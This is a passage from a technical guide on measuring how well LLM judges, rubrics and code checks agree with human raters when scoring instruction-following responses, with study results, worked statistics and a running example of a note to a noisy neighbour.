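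Adding the human-written response to the prompt raised GPT-4's agreement with people from 59.4% to 62.6%, a gain of 3.2 percentage points and the largest of the four judges. Agreement rose by 1.6 points for GPT-4 Turbo and 1.7 for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model. It fell by 1.9 points for the smallest judge, perhaps because that judge treated the reference as the only right answer.

The averages hide large differences between tasks:

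| Task | ROUGE | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama with reference | Another person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 52.4% | 65.3% | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| Open questions | 57.3% | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.5% |
| Questions about a given text | 70.3% | 64.8% | 73.0% | 71.9% |
| Writing something new | 58.0% | 64.1% | 70.3% | 66.3% |
| Rewriting | 70.4% | 73.4% | 75.4% | 69.9% |
| All 11 categories | 60.3% | 66.2% | 67.9% | 67.0% |

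References helped most with questions about a given text and with new writing, which would include the neighbour's note. They made this judge worse at evaluating brainstorming, where one person's list of ideas is a poor guide to the quality of another list. On open questions, choosing the shorter response matched people's choices 61.6% of the time, more often than any judge did. An evaluator should try simple rules like this before paying for a judge.

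Lyu and colleagues then chose the best method for each category, which raised overall agreement to 69.4%. That figure is probably a little too high, because they chose the methods on the same pairs they used to calculate it. Choosing a method for each category is still a sound idea, and their results give no reason to use one scorer for every kind of request.

A reference response works better as context for a judge model than as one of the responses being compared. When Lyu and colleagues asked judge models to compare models' responses directly with human-written ones, every judge strongly preferred the models' responses. When the judges were given references as context, human-written references improved their agreement with people more than references written by GPT-4 Turbo did.

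#### Instructions and examples

Lyu and colleagues also adapted their judge's prompt from the guidelines they gave their human annotators. The judge agreed with people 68.4% of the time with two worked examples from those guidelines, 66.2% with examples from another benchmark, AlpacaEval, and 65.6% with no examples.

They conclude that judges and human annotators should work from the same guidelines. Their results support sharing examples more than sharing instructions. Without any examples, AlpacaEval's instructions did slightly better (66.3%) than those adapted from the annotators' guidelines. Adding a few examples that the annotators also saw is therefore a more promising change to the judge's prompt than adapting their instructions.

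#### The scale

The range of the scale also matters. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six language models scored 150 items, drawn equally from six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Fractions were allowed on every scale. The study compared the people's average scores with the models' using the intraclass correlation (ICC), where 1 means perfect agreement. Unlike ordinary correlation, the ICC falls when one group scores consistently higher than the other.

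The ICC was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. The evidence against 0–10 is stronger than the evidence for 0–5 over 0–100. Among individual judges, GPT-4o did slightly better on 0–5 than on 0–100 (0.816 against 0.810), while Mistral 7B did better on 0–100 (0.643 against 0.596).

The best scale also depends on the task. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, 0–10 did best, with an ICC of 0.570 against 0.517 for 0–5. Each benchmark contributed only 25 items, so neither result is enough to choose a scale for a new task. A scale of 0–5 is a reasonable default, and an evaluator with some human labels can test the alternatives with little extra work.

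Scores from different scales are not interchangeable, even after rescaling. When the same judge scored the same MT-Bench responses on two scales, the intraclass correlation between the two sets of scores averaged only about 0.74. On ToxiGen, a toxic-language benchmark, it was about 0.95. An evaluator who changes the scale halfway through a project should therefore score the old responses again.

### Rubric grading

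In rubric grading, the judge gives a verdict on each criterion in a checklist like the ones raters use. Writing the criteria takes a lot of work. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,593 criteria for 101 research questions. One expert drafted each question and its criteria, a second reviewed them with the first until both were satisfied, and a third made the final changes. The benchmark took more than 2,800 hours of human work, or about an hour per criterion.

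Each criterion has a weight from −5 to +5. Negative weights are for faults, so they count when the fault is present. If $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$ and $m_i$ is 1 for "satisfied", 0.5 for "partially satisfied" and 0 for "not satisfied", the score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{w_i > 0} w_i}$$

The denominator sums only the positive weights, so a perfect response scores 1. The small rubric below covers three of the notes quoted earlier: those to Sam and from Flat 3, and "Turn it down at night or I'm calling the police".

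| Criterion | Weight | To Sam | From Flat 3 | Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for less noise at night | +5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sounds friendly | +3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives a reason | +2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Threatens the neighbour | −4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Score | | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.10 |

The note from Flat 3 asks for "quieter evenings", which a judge might count as only partly asking for quiet at night.

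Even with weights, meeting minor criteria can make up for a flaw that makes a response unusable. For example, a friendly note that mentions the thin walls but never asks for quiet would score 0.5. Sharma and colleagues call criteria mandatory if their weight is 4 or 5, positive or negative, but failing one doesn't cap the score. Evaluators who want to know whether responses are usable should also report how many meet every mandatory criterion.

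#### Two verdicts or three

Sharma and colleagues compared three judges (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) with nine experts on 303 responses. They measured agreement using macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each verdict. F1 combines precision (the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that the experts agreed with) and recall (the share of the experts' verdicts of that kind that the judge also gave). Macro F1 was between 0.72 and 0.76 with two possible verdicts, and between 0.53 and 0.57 with three.

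Using two verdicts instead of three helped because the judge and the experts no longer had to agree on what counts as "partially satisfied". But Sharma and colleagues produced the binary verdicts by merging "partially satisfied" into "not satisfied", so the comparison doesn't show that a judge makes better decisions when asked a yes-or-no question. Macro F1 is also easier to raise with fewer options. Random guessing among equally common verdicts gives a macro F1 of about 0.5 with two verdicts and 0.33 with three, a difference almost as large as the observed one.

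There is still a good case for binary verdicts. They are simpler to check against human labels, and in this study they ranked the three research systems in the same order as the three-way verdicts did. However, they capture less detail. For example, the score of the note from Flat 3 would drop from 0.75 to 0.50.

#### Rubrics written by models

Expert rubrics are expensive, but having a language model write even part of them can make automatic scoring less accurate. When Sharma and colleagues had a language model expand and rephrase the experts' criteria, macro F1 for binary verdicts fell by about 0.2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. Short examples written by people, such as the name of a relevant study or policy, raised it by 0.01 to 0.03.

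Dhole (2026), in *RubricRAG*, had Qwen3-14B write whole rubrics for health questions and compared them with physicians' rubrics. When the model saw only the question, its criteria were sensible but generic. For a question from someone in labour at a rural health post, its rubric rewarded urgent transfer but missed the physicians' advice to work with the staff while waiting for transport. Qwen3-14B is a fairly small open model, so stronger ones may do better.

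Across 300 questions, scores from the model's rubrics had a rank correlation of 0.43 with scores from the physicians' rubrics. When the prompt included physicians' rubrics for similar questions, the correlation rose to 0.55, though the new rubrics were more repetitive.

A more basic fault is that a model-written rubric can subtract points for doing the right thing. In Dhole's example, the model gave −5 points to "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications". The equivalent in the rubric for the neighbour's note would be a weight of −4 on "Does not threaten the neighbour". Such errors may explain why the same responses averaged 0.37 with the physicians' rubrics and −0.04 with the ones the model wrote from the question alone. A person can find these sign errors much faster than they can write a rubric, so anyone who uses model-written criteria should at least check for them.

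Evaluators can also use human labels to set the weights. In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model propose criteria, added existing metrics that seemed relevant, and used fewer than 100 human ratings to weight them. They measured agreement with human ratings using Kendall's tau. For product descriptions, with Qwen3-32B as the judge, tau was 0.27 for a plain judge and 0.38 for the weighted combination. For travel plans, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, tau fell from 0.20 to −0.03, but both travel-plan figures are very uncertain because there were only 72 plans. Learned weights seem worth trying, but they need testing on labels that weren't used to set them.

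### Dividing the work

A sensible rule is to use code for whatever code can decide, a language model judge for meaning, and people for whatever neither has been shown to score well. For example, if a user asks for a joke that would make one particular neighbour laugh, a person should probably read the response.

Researchers already divide work between code and judges much this way. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses code to score IFEval and IFBench, and a judge to score FollowBench, whose constraints include style and situation. Some benchmarks use both on the same instructions. For example, according to the survey of earlier benchmarks in *LIFT* (2026), ComplexBench combines rules with GPT-4 to answer yes-or-no questions about 1,150 instructions.

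*The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) tests the rule. Four language models judged whether 320 AI-written performance reviews and career statements followed their instructions. Each judge repeated every evaluation 90 times, at the setting meant to make its output most repeatable. The verdicts were the same more than 99% of the time for both objective and subjective instructions.

The judges' reasons varied much more. When asked whether a performance review kept to 200 words, a judge might count 185 words in one run and 192 in the next. On average, the most common count appeared in 19% of the runs for performance reviews and 30% for career statements. Shergadwala presents these percentages as measures of stability, but they are also upper limits on how often the counts were right, since a text has only one correct word count, apart from small differences over hyphenated words. The verdicts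 may still have been right, because a judge can tell that a short review is under 200 words without counting accurately. Near the limit the judge would be guessing, while code would give the exact count at almost no cost.

The study therefore supports the first part of the rule but provides little evidence for the second. Verdicts on tone were the most stable, but stable verdicts can still be wrong, since a judge that passed every response would be perfectly stable. Peng and colleagues' test, described earlier, provides better evidence, because a judge picked the better response on style and content far more often than code did. That shows only that judges are better than code at this task, so an evaluator still has to check whether they are good enough.

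Deciding which criteria to check with code and which to leave to a judge also takes some care. Shergadwala classes "uses the active voice" as objective but leaves it to a judge, because the grammar is too complicated for simple code. He recommends an exact text search to check whether a response mentions a particular project. That works if the instruction requires the exact name, but if a paraphrase is acceptable, the search will reject good responses for the same reason that ROUGE-L does.

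Human ratings are most useful where people agree with one another but the judges don't agree with them. In Li and colleagues' MT-Bench sample, the twelve people's average scores on the 0–5 scale had a reliability of 0.90, so another twelve similar people would probably have given much the same averages. The six judges' average agreed with theirs at only 0.52, so the judges missed much of a stable human opinion. For brainstorming in Lyu and colleagues' data, people agreed with each other no more than the best judges agreed with them. One person's verdict on a list of ideas would therefore be no more reliable than a judge's, though human labels would still show how divided opinion is.

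## Testing an automatic scorer against human raters

Before relying on an automatic scorer, an evaluator needs to know how often its scores match those of human raters on the kind of responses it will score. Testing this takes only a modest number of human labels, but an unfair comparison can make a mediocre scorer look better than human raters.

### Running the test

The evaluator first draws a random sample of the responses that the judge will score. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a statistical test for deciding whether to use a judge, and states that about 100 responses are often enough. Measuring the judge's error rates takes more responses. In the earlier table of 200 responses, raters rejected only 80, so the judge's specificity of 70% has a margin of error of 10 percentage points either way.

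Some evaluators sample rare kinds of items more heavily. Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) did this in *ANCHOR* when they tested a judge of coding agents, which are AI systems that edit software. ANCHOR's instructions constrain how the agent works, for example by limiting which files it may change. They balanced a sample of 480 checklist items across ten categories of constraint, although the three largest categories contain 55% of the benchmark's individual constraints and the three smallest only 6%. Balancing lets evaluators examine the rare categories, but the overall agreement describes the balanced sample, so estimating agreement on the whole benchmark would require weighting each category by its share of the benchmark.

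Raters should not see the judge's verdicts, which could influence their own. In ANCHOR, five senior engineers who had not helped build the benchmark labelled every item without seeing the judge's output. They saw the same excerpt of the agent's work as the judge, which makes the comparison fair. But if an excerpt leaves out something important, the engineers and the judge will probably make the same mistake, and the test won't reveal it. Showing raters the full record for a few items would reveal such mistakes.

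It is also best to decide in advance how to count missing verdicts. In Han and Kim's study, Claude Opus refused 76 of 10,000 requests and Claude Sonnet refused 39, too few to matter much. But refusals are more common on sensitive topics, and leaving them out would inflate the score of a judge that refuses the hard cases. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) replaced invalid answers with randomly drawn verdicts, so a judge that often refused got a lower score.

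Kappa is a suitable measure of agreement for pass-or-fail verdicts, and Krippendorff's alpha for ordered scores. Percentage agreement can be nearly useless when most responses are good. In *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026), judges answered "yes", "partial" or "no" to whether responses met each of 653 constraints. The human label was "yes" for 555 constraints, so a scorer that always answered "yes" would agree with the human labels 85% of the time. Eight of the eleven judge set-ups did worse, including every version of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the best reached only 85.8%. Macro F1 is more informative here, because always answering "yes" would score 0.31, while the judges scored between 0.44 and 0.64.

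A judge's scores can correlate highly with human scores even when the judge agrees with humans less closely than they agree with each other. Of the 54 judges in *Judge's Verdict*, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those also had a kappa close to that between humans.

Finally, the evaluator breaks the results down by task and by model. ANCHOR's judge agreed with the majority of the engineers on 89.4% of items, with a kappa of 0.78. Kappa was 0.86 on items that a fixed rule could check and 0.79 on simple questions of meaning. It fell to 0.69 on whether the agent had done things in the right order or prioritised the right requirement, partly because the judge was more lenient than the engineers. ANCHOR uses code wherever a rule is enough, so in practice the judge scores a harder mix of items than the one used to calculate the overall kappa.

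Agreement with human raters on one kind of task is weak evidence of agreement on another. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which covers marketing ideas, the rank correlation between automatic judges and human panels was typically no higher than 0.35. Measuring agreement separately for each category can reveal such differences, but the estimates are imprecise when categories are small. If an evaluator splits 480 items evenly into ten categories, an agreement rate of 90% within one category has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

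### Item-level errors and model rankings

As an earlier example showed, a judge can make many mistakes on single responses and still rank models correctly. This also holds when it makes mistakes in both directions. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.60 on every model's responses. If raters accept a share $\theta$ of a model's responses, the judge will on average pass a share

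$$q = 0.70\,\theta + 0.40\,(1-\theta) = 0.40 + 0.30\,\theta$$

For three models, this gives:

| Model | Raters accept | Judge passes | Item-level agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 64% | 68% |
| B | 60% | 58% | 66% |
| C | 40% | 52% | 64% |

The judge is wrong about a third of the responses, and its kappa is only 0.30, but it still ranks the models correctly. Any judge will do so if its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, both are the same for every model, and there are enough responses.

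*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) analyses this condition and finds that consistent behaviour by the judge is enough to identify the ranking when there are two possible scores, but not when there are three or more. For example, if model A partly meets every criterion, for half marks each, and model B fully meets 60% of its criteria and fails the rest, raters would give A 0.5 and B 0.6. A judge that always counts "partial" as "yes" would treat both models the same way, but it would give A 1.0 and B 0.6, reversing the ranking. This mistake is realistic, since Lee, Koh and colleagues found that judges labelled partly met constraints "yes" more often than "partial".

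Even with two possible scores, a weak judge makes it harder to rank models correctly. In the table, it shrinks each 20-point gap between models to 6 points. With 100 responses per model, it would rank A below B by chance about one time in five, compared with about one time in 300 with 1,000 responses.

Bias can also reverse a small gap more easily. If the judge's bias favoured B over A by 7 points, B would score higher even though raters accept far more of A's responses. With the better judge from the earlier table (sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.70), the bias would have to exceed 12 points. Measuring a judge's bias on one model to within 6 points takes about 360 human labels if the judge is wrong a third of the time. For the better judge, which is wrong 18% of the time, measuring it to within 12 points takes about 50.

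The usual item-level test can miss this kind of bias because it ignores which model wrote each response. Gera and colleagues designed JuStRank to look for it. They compared 48 judges' model rankings with the human ranking, and also measured each judge's bias towards particular models and its decisiveness, meaning how much it exaggerates the gaps between models.

*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) gives an extreme example from search engines. The study compared language-model-based systems for ranking search results with artificial "oracle" systems of controlled quality. The automatic judges placed every system based on a language model above oracle systems that human assessments had placed higher. An evaluator can check for this bias by comparing the judge's pass rate with the raters' for each model separately.

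ANCHOR's results are a milder case of close agreement on model rankings despite errors on individual items. The judge disagreed with the engineers on about one item in ten, but the rank correlation between the human and judge-based rankings was 0.96. Zhu and colleagues point out that this correlation doesn't test the judge alone, because the human ranking used only the 480 labelled items and the judge's ranking used the whole benchmark. The human ranking must also be rough, since 480 items would be only about 25 for each of the 19 systems.

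The systems were also easy to tell apart. They met between 31% and 69% of the checklist items, and a judge can make many mistakes without confusing systems at opposite ends of that range. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* likewise found that the correlation between human and judge rankings depended heavily on which systems were included. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) test judges on pairs of models with similar capability because this is closer to how developers use judges. ANCHOR's 0.96 is little reassurance for someone choosing between two such models.

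### A fair human baseline

A kappa of 0.6 may be excellent on a task where people often disagree but poor on one where they rarely do, so evaluators compare the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another. A common version of this comparison favours the judge because it scores the judge against a pooled label but scores each rater against a single colleague, who makes more mistakes than the group.

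In the earlier example, each rater is right 80% of the time and a majority of three is right 90% of the time. Two raters agree with each other on only 68% of responses, while a judge that is right 75% of the time agrees with the majority on 70%. The judge appears to be better than the raters, although it is less accurate than each of them, because the majority is easier to agree with than a single rater.

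The remedy is to set one human rater aside, pool the other raters' labels, and measure how often the held-out rater matches the pooled label. In this example, a held-out rater agrees with the majority of three others 74% of the time, so the judge's 70% is correctly below the human figure.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, applied this comparison to three existing datasets from software engineering. These contained 1,163 summaries of code with three raters each, 400 commit messages (notes in which programmers describe a change to their code) with six, and 124 pieces of code that nine students had rated for readability. For each dataset they took the judge that the original study had found best: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4 and Mistral Large respectively. Some of the results, in Krippendorff's alpha, were:

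| What the raters scored | Judge against pooled label | Raters against one another | Held-out rater against the others' pooled label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy of code summaries (Java) | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Adequacy of code summaries (Python) | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Commit messages: what changed | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Commit messages: why it changed | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Readability of code | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

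In the last two rows, the judge seems to beat people under the unfair comparison but falls behind the held-out rater. Neither shortfall is statistically significant, so the data don't prove that the judge is worse, but they remove the evidence that it was better. He and colleagues also tried an analysis without pooling, which treats the judge as one more rater and measures how well it agrees with each person individually. People agreed better with one another than with the judge in all nine comparisons, and only for readability could the difference have been due to chance.

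Held-out comparisons need enough raters, and He and colleagues recommend at least four. With three, setting one aside leaves only two to pool, which removes little noise. The comparison also isn't perfectly even, because the judge is compared with the pooled label of the whole panel and the held-out rater with that of a panel one person smaller.

### Disputed items

Researchers sometimes look separately at the responses on which raters disagreed, where automatic judges can appear to outperform humans. On code summaries that had received three different adequacy scores, GPT-4 Turbo's alpha with the pooled label was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python. Held-out raters, who were the fair baseline, had an alpha of about zero.

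The way these summaries were chosen explains the result. Even raters who broadly agree sometimes give different scores by chance, and sorting by disagreement picks out those cases, so the raters' agreement on them is bound to be low. The judge's score played no part in the selection, so the selection doesn't push it away from the middle of the panel's scores.

He and colleagues used two controls for this. In one, a human rater took the judge's place, and summaries counted as disputed when the other two raters disagreed. This human "judge" appeared to beat the other raters by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, while GPT-4 Turbo's lead on the same summaries was only 0.26 and 0.30. Selecting disputed summaries can therefore be enough to produce a lead as large as GPT-4 Turbo's.

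The other control needs at least six raters, so He and colleagues used it on the commit messages. Three raters decided which messages were disputed, and the other three provided the human baseline. He and colleagues averaged the results over all 20 ways of splitting the panel. On disputed messages about why the code had changed, GPT-4's lead over people was 0.24 under the unfair comparison. The lead fell to 0.06 with a held-out rater and was no longer significant, and it fell to 0.03 with the split panel. GPT-4 was still 0.07 ahead when compared with individual raters, so it may be about as good as a person on these messages.

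Newer models did not clearly improve on the original judges. He and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and two methods that combine several AI agents. None of the five beat the original judges in more than four of the nine comparisons. The agent-based methods matched the held-out raters on readability, but people agreed so little about readability that the result is hard to interpret.

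For ranking judges by a single number, He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA). For each item $i$, let $H_i$ be the average distance between two raters' scores, $J_i$ the average distance between the judge's score and a rater's, and $R_i$ the distance expected if a score is drawn at random from all the human scores. Then

$$\mathrm{HCA} = \frac{\sum_i w_i (R_i - J_i)}{\sum_i w_i (R_i - H_i)}, \qquad w_i = \max(0,\, R_i - H_i)$$

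A score of 0 means the scorer does no better than random scoring, and a score of 1 means it is as close to the raters as they are to one another. Items on which people agree get the most weight. If all five ratings are equally common, an item that three people rated 5 has a weight of 2, while one rated 1, 3 and 5 has a weight of 0. GPT-4 scored 0.87 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.76 on why the code had changed. All three newer models scored below 0 on the conciseness of Java summaries, so random ratings would have been closer to people's.

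All of these numbers come from software tasks, and judges may do better or worse on notes to neighbours. But the problem with the unfair baseline is arithmetic, so it will arise wherever raters disagree.

### The alternative annotator test

The held-out comparison shows how a judge measures up to a rater, but the evaluator still has to decide whether to use it. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the comparison into a statistical test with a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three raters and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items. The steps are:

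1. Set one rater aside. For each item, measure how closely the judge matches the remaining raters and how closely the set-aside rater matches them.
2. Calculate $\rho_J$, the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the rater, and $\rho_R$, the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether $\rho_J$ is high enough, allowing for the judge's lower cost.
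4. Repeat for every rater and correct for having run several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

The hypotheses in the third step are

$$H_0: \rho_J \le \rho_R - \varepsilon \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: \rho_J > \rho_R - \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is how much worse than a rater the judge may be, given that it is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers.

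With this allowance, a judge can pass even if each expert does better than it nearly twice as often as the reverse. Suppose that on 100 responses the judge and an expert do equally well 72 times, the judge does better 10 times and the expert does better 18 times. Then $\rho_J$ is 0.82 and $\rho_R$ is 0.90. The difference of 0.08 is well within the allowance of 0.2, and a paired t-test gives a p-value of about 0.01. The judge passes if the results are similar for the other raters.

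Passing therefore justifies using the judge instead of hiring another rater of the same kind for the same task, when the saving is worth some loss of quality. It doesn't show that the judge is better than people, and a judge could pass while favouring one of the models.

The test also rewards agreement with the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical verdicts, the best possible judge always predicts the majority verdict. If 60% of users like jokes in a note to the neighbour, that judge would approve every joke, and the other 40% would have no influence on the score.

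A failed test is harder to interpret. It can mean that the judge is poor, that there were too few items or that the raters disagreed too much to give a clear target. Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, the closest of the ten to open-ended instruction following. GPT-4o matched the majority there 68% of the time but won against none of the three experts. The experts agreed on only 66% of comparisons, so disagreement in the labels probably contributed to the failure.

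The prompt also affected the results. On SummEval, a set of rated summaries, no model passed without examples, but two passed when the prompt contained four examples with human scores. Asking models to reason step by step often made the results worse.

The alternative annotator test works best when the same people have labelled all the items, which is rare in crowdsourced data. *AltRA-Test* removes this requirement. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws several human labels for each and replaces one of them with the automatic judge's label. The judge passes if these mixed sets of labels agree about as well as the all-human sets. Judges passed in about half of the real cases, and whether they passed depended most on the task.

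### Large comparisons of judges

Bavaresco and colleagues also found that agreement depends heavily on the task. They tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, a benchmark of more than 70,000 human-labelled items from 20 datasets. On datasets with categorical labels, GPT-4o's kappa averaged 0.28 but ranged from −0.24 on conversation safety to 0.84 on LLMBar-Natural, where the judge picks which of two responses follows an instruction better. Instruction following was thus one of the easier tasks for judges.

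Matching human raters was much harder on LLMBar-Adversarial, where the worse response can look more polished. Kappa fell to 0.58 for GPT-4o and from 0.54 to 0.06 for Mixtral 8x7B, an open model. An evaluator who tests a judge only on ordinary pairs may not notice that an attractive style can mislead the judge.

Two other results affect how the human labels should be collected. On graded scores, every model matched non-experts more closely than experts, so a test against crowdworkers may overstate how well a judge would match experts. The models also matched human ratings of human-written text more closely than ratings of model-written text, so the labels should be for model responses if that is what the judge will score.

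Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *REIFE*, asked whether the choice of model or prompt matters more. They combined 25 open models with 15 evaluation methods, making 375 judges, and tested them on 1,030 human-labelled pairs of responses from four datasets. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the accuracy. The models' ranking stayed much the same whichever method was used, but the best method depended on the model. PrePair, which analyses each response separately before comparing them, had the highest average accuracy but came seventh when each method was paired with its best model. An evaluator can therefore shortlist models using one simple prompt, but should test prompts on the model that will do the scoring.

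Elaborate prompts were not reliably better. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o judged 85.7% of pairs correctly on average, compared with 81.1% to 83.0% with prompts from AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench, three popular benchmarks. On MT-Bench, however, those three prompts beat the simple one by 3 to 4 points. Liu and colleagues note that these benchmarks were validated on rankings of whole models, and a prompt that works well for that may not be the best for judging single responses.

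Judges are also much better at confirming that a response meets a constraint than at detecting that it doesn't. Wen and colleagues tested 22 judges on IF-RewardBench, the set of demanding instructions described earlier. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of them, had an F1 of 0.91 for constraints that responses met and 0.68 for constraints they broke. The human baseline scored 0.92 and 0.74, respectively. Some small open models scored below 0.30 on broken constraints.

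These errors carried over to the ranking of responses to the same instruction. Gemini 3 Pro's tau with the correct order was 0.61, compared with 0.76 for people and at most 0.42 for the open models. The human baseline was demanding because it came from a new team of annotators and inspectors who followed the original labelling procedure. One person working alone would probably have done worse.

In Wen and colleagues' breakdowns, judges did best on numbers and format, which code can often check, and worst on style and on whether a response suits the situation, so these last two most need checking against human raters. The judges were also worse at ranking stronger models' responses, which differ less in quality. A judge that worked well on older models therefore needs testing again on newer, stronger ones.

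Giving the judge a checklist of constraints helped. GLM-4.6, an open model, had a tau of 0.42 when it checked the constraints one at a time and 0.27 when it compared whole responses. The difference was smaller for Gemini 3 Flash (0.57 against 0.51). Turning off GLM-4.6's reasoning lowered its checklist result to 0.28.

Reasoning can make a judge less consistent. Lee, Koh and colleagues ran each MCJudgeBench judge five times on the same responses, at a setting that lets its output vary. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict at least once on 3% of the constraints without reasoning and on 14% with it, although reasoning raised its macro F1 slightly, from 0.59 to 0.60. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became more accurate and slightly more consistent with reasoning. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, changed its verdict on 35% of the constraints, so a single run would be a poor predictor of the next.

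## Investigating cases where scorer and raters disagree

In the earlier table of 200 responses, the judge passed 24 that the raters rejected and failed 12 that they accepted. The table counts all 36 disagreements as the judge's mistakes, which assumes the human labels are right. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* points out that a mismatch can also mean the human label is wrong, or that the text and the instructions allow several defensible readings. An evaluator can fix vague instructions but not a difference in taste, so it helps to distinguish four causes: scorer error, rater error, an unclear criterion, and reasonable differences of opinion.

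### Sorting the disagreements

The reviewer should be someone who gave none of the original labels and doesn't know which verdict came from the judge. For each response, the steps are:

1. Check whatever has a definite answer, by counting words, looking up facts and comparing the response with the request. If this settles the verdict, whichever side got it wrong has erred.
2. Otherwise, show the response to five new raters who haven't seen the earlier verdicts. Ask each for a verdict and a one-sentence reason. If at least four agree, treat the side that differs from them as mistaken.
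3. If the new raters split, compare their reasons. If they understood the criterion differently, it is unclear. Rewrite it and ask another group.
4. If they understood it in the same way and still split, reasonable people differ.

Requiring four out of five raters to agree is a loose cut-off. If half of all users would accept a response, five raters will still split 4–1 or 5–0 by chance 37.5% of the time, and users will seem to agree about the response when they don't. With ten raters and a cut-off of eight, this happens 11% of the time.

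The 36 disagreements might divide as follows. The numbers are invented, and the examples come from the note to the upstairs neighbour.

| Cause | Judge passed, raters rejected | Judge failed, raters accepted | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer erred | 14 | 3 | The judge passes "I like music too!", which asks for nothing |
| Rater erred | 2 | 5 | Raters accept "my bedroom sits right above your speakers", but the neighbour lives upstairs |
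| Criterion unclear | 5 | 2 | "Quieter evenings" may or may not count as "at night" |
| Reasonable people differ | 3 | 2 | Some raters enjoy a joke in the note and others find it rude |
| Total | 24 | 12 | |

Correcting the seven rater errors lowers the human score from 60% to 58.5%, because two rejected responses become accepted and five accepted ones become rejected. Agreement rises from 82% to 85.5%, the judge's sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.94, and its specificity from 0.70 to 0.73.

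These corrections bias the judge's measured accuracy upward, however, because reviewing only the disagreements can remove errors wrongly counted against the judge but can't find errors it shares with the raters. For example, *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) re-read 46 records on which GPT-4o or o3-mini differed from a dataset's annotators. It attributed 13 of GPT-4o's 31 supposed errors and 10 of o3-mini's 35 to the annotators, and suggested that GPT-4o's real accuracy was 91% and o3-mini's was 87.5%. Both figures are probably too high, since the study re-read only the disputed records.

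Mixing a random sample of agreements into the review can reveal mistakes that the scorer and raters share. If a sample of 40 from the 164 agreements contained one shared mistake, the full set would probably contain about four. With agreements mixed in, the reviewer also can't assume that every item is in dispute.

### Scorer errors

When the judge is wrong, its explanation can show what went wrong. In preliminary checks for *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) used a criterion that passes a response only if it asks the user no follow-up questions. The test response consisted entirely of follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that the response failed because it asked follow-up questions, but then returned the verdict "met". GPT-6 Luna also passed the response, but gave no explanation.

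Haiku recognised the follow-up questions but then inverted the verdict, probably because the criterion is phrased negatively. An evaluator who saw only the verdict might conclude that Haiku can't recognise a follow-up question. Rewording the criterion is a more promising fix than changing the judge.

The evaluator can also run the judge several more times on the same response. If the verdict keeps changing, the mistake is partly due to chance, and taking the majority verdict may remove it. A mistake that recurs in every run needs a change to the prompt or a different scorer, or a statistical correction if it comes from a general bias such as favouring long responses. In either case, the human label stays the same and the mistake still counts as the judge's error. The evaluator should test any new prompt on responses that were not used to write it.

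### Rater errors

Raters are more likely to miss faults that take effort to check. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone makes this worse. Five models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A hidden instruction told them to sound authoritative or cautious, or to use simple or complex language, and some responses had no such instruction. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each response and were told to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers then checked 300 of the responses themselves. Leaving out refusals, these were the shares of responses marked as containing a factual error:

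| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative responses, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' figures are rough because each covers only about 60 responses, and the researchers acknowledge that they weren't unbiased checkers. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be chance, but the gap between crowdworkers and researchers is too large to be chance, except in the cautious responses.

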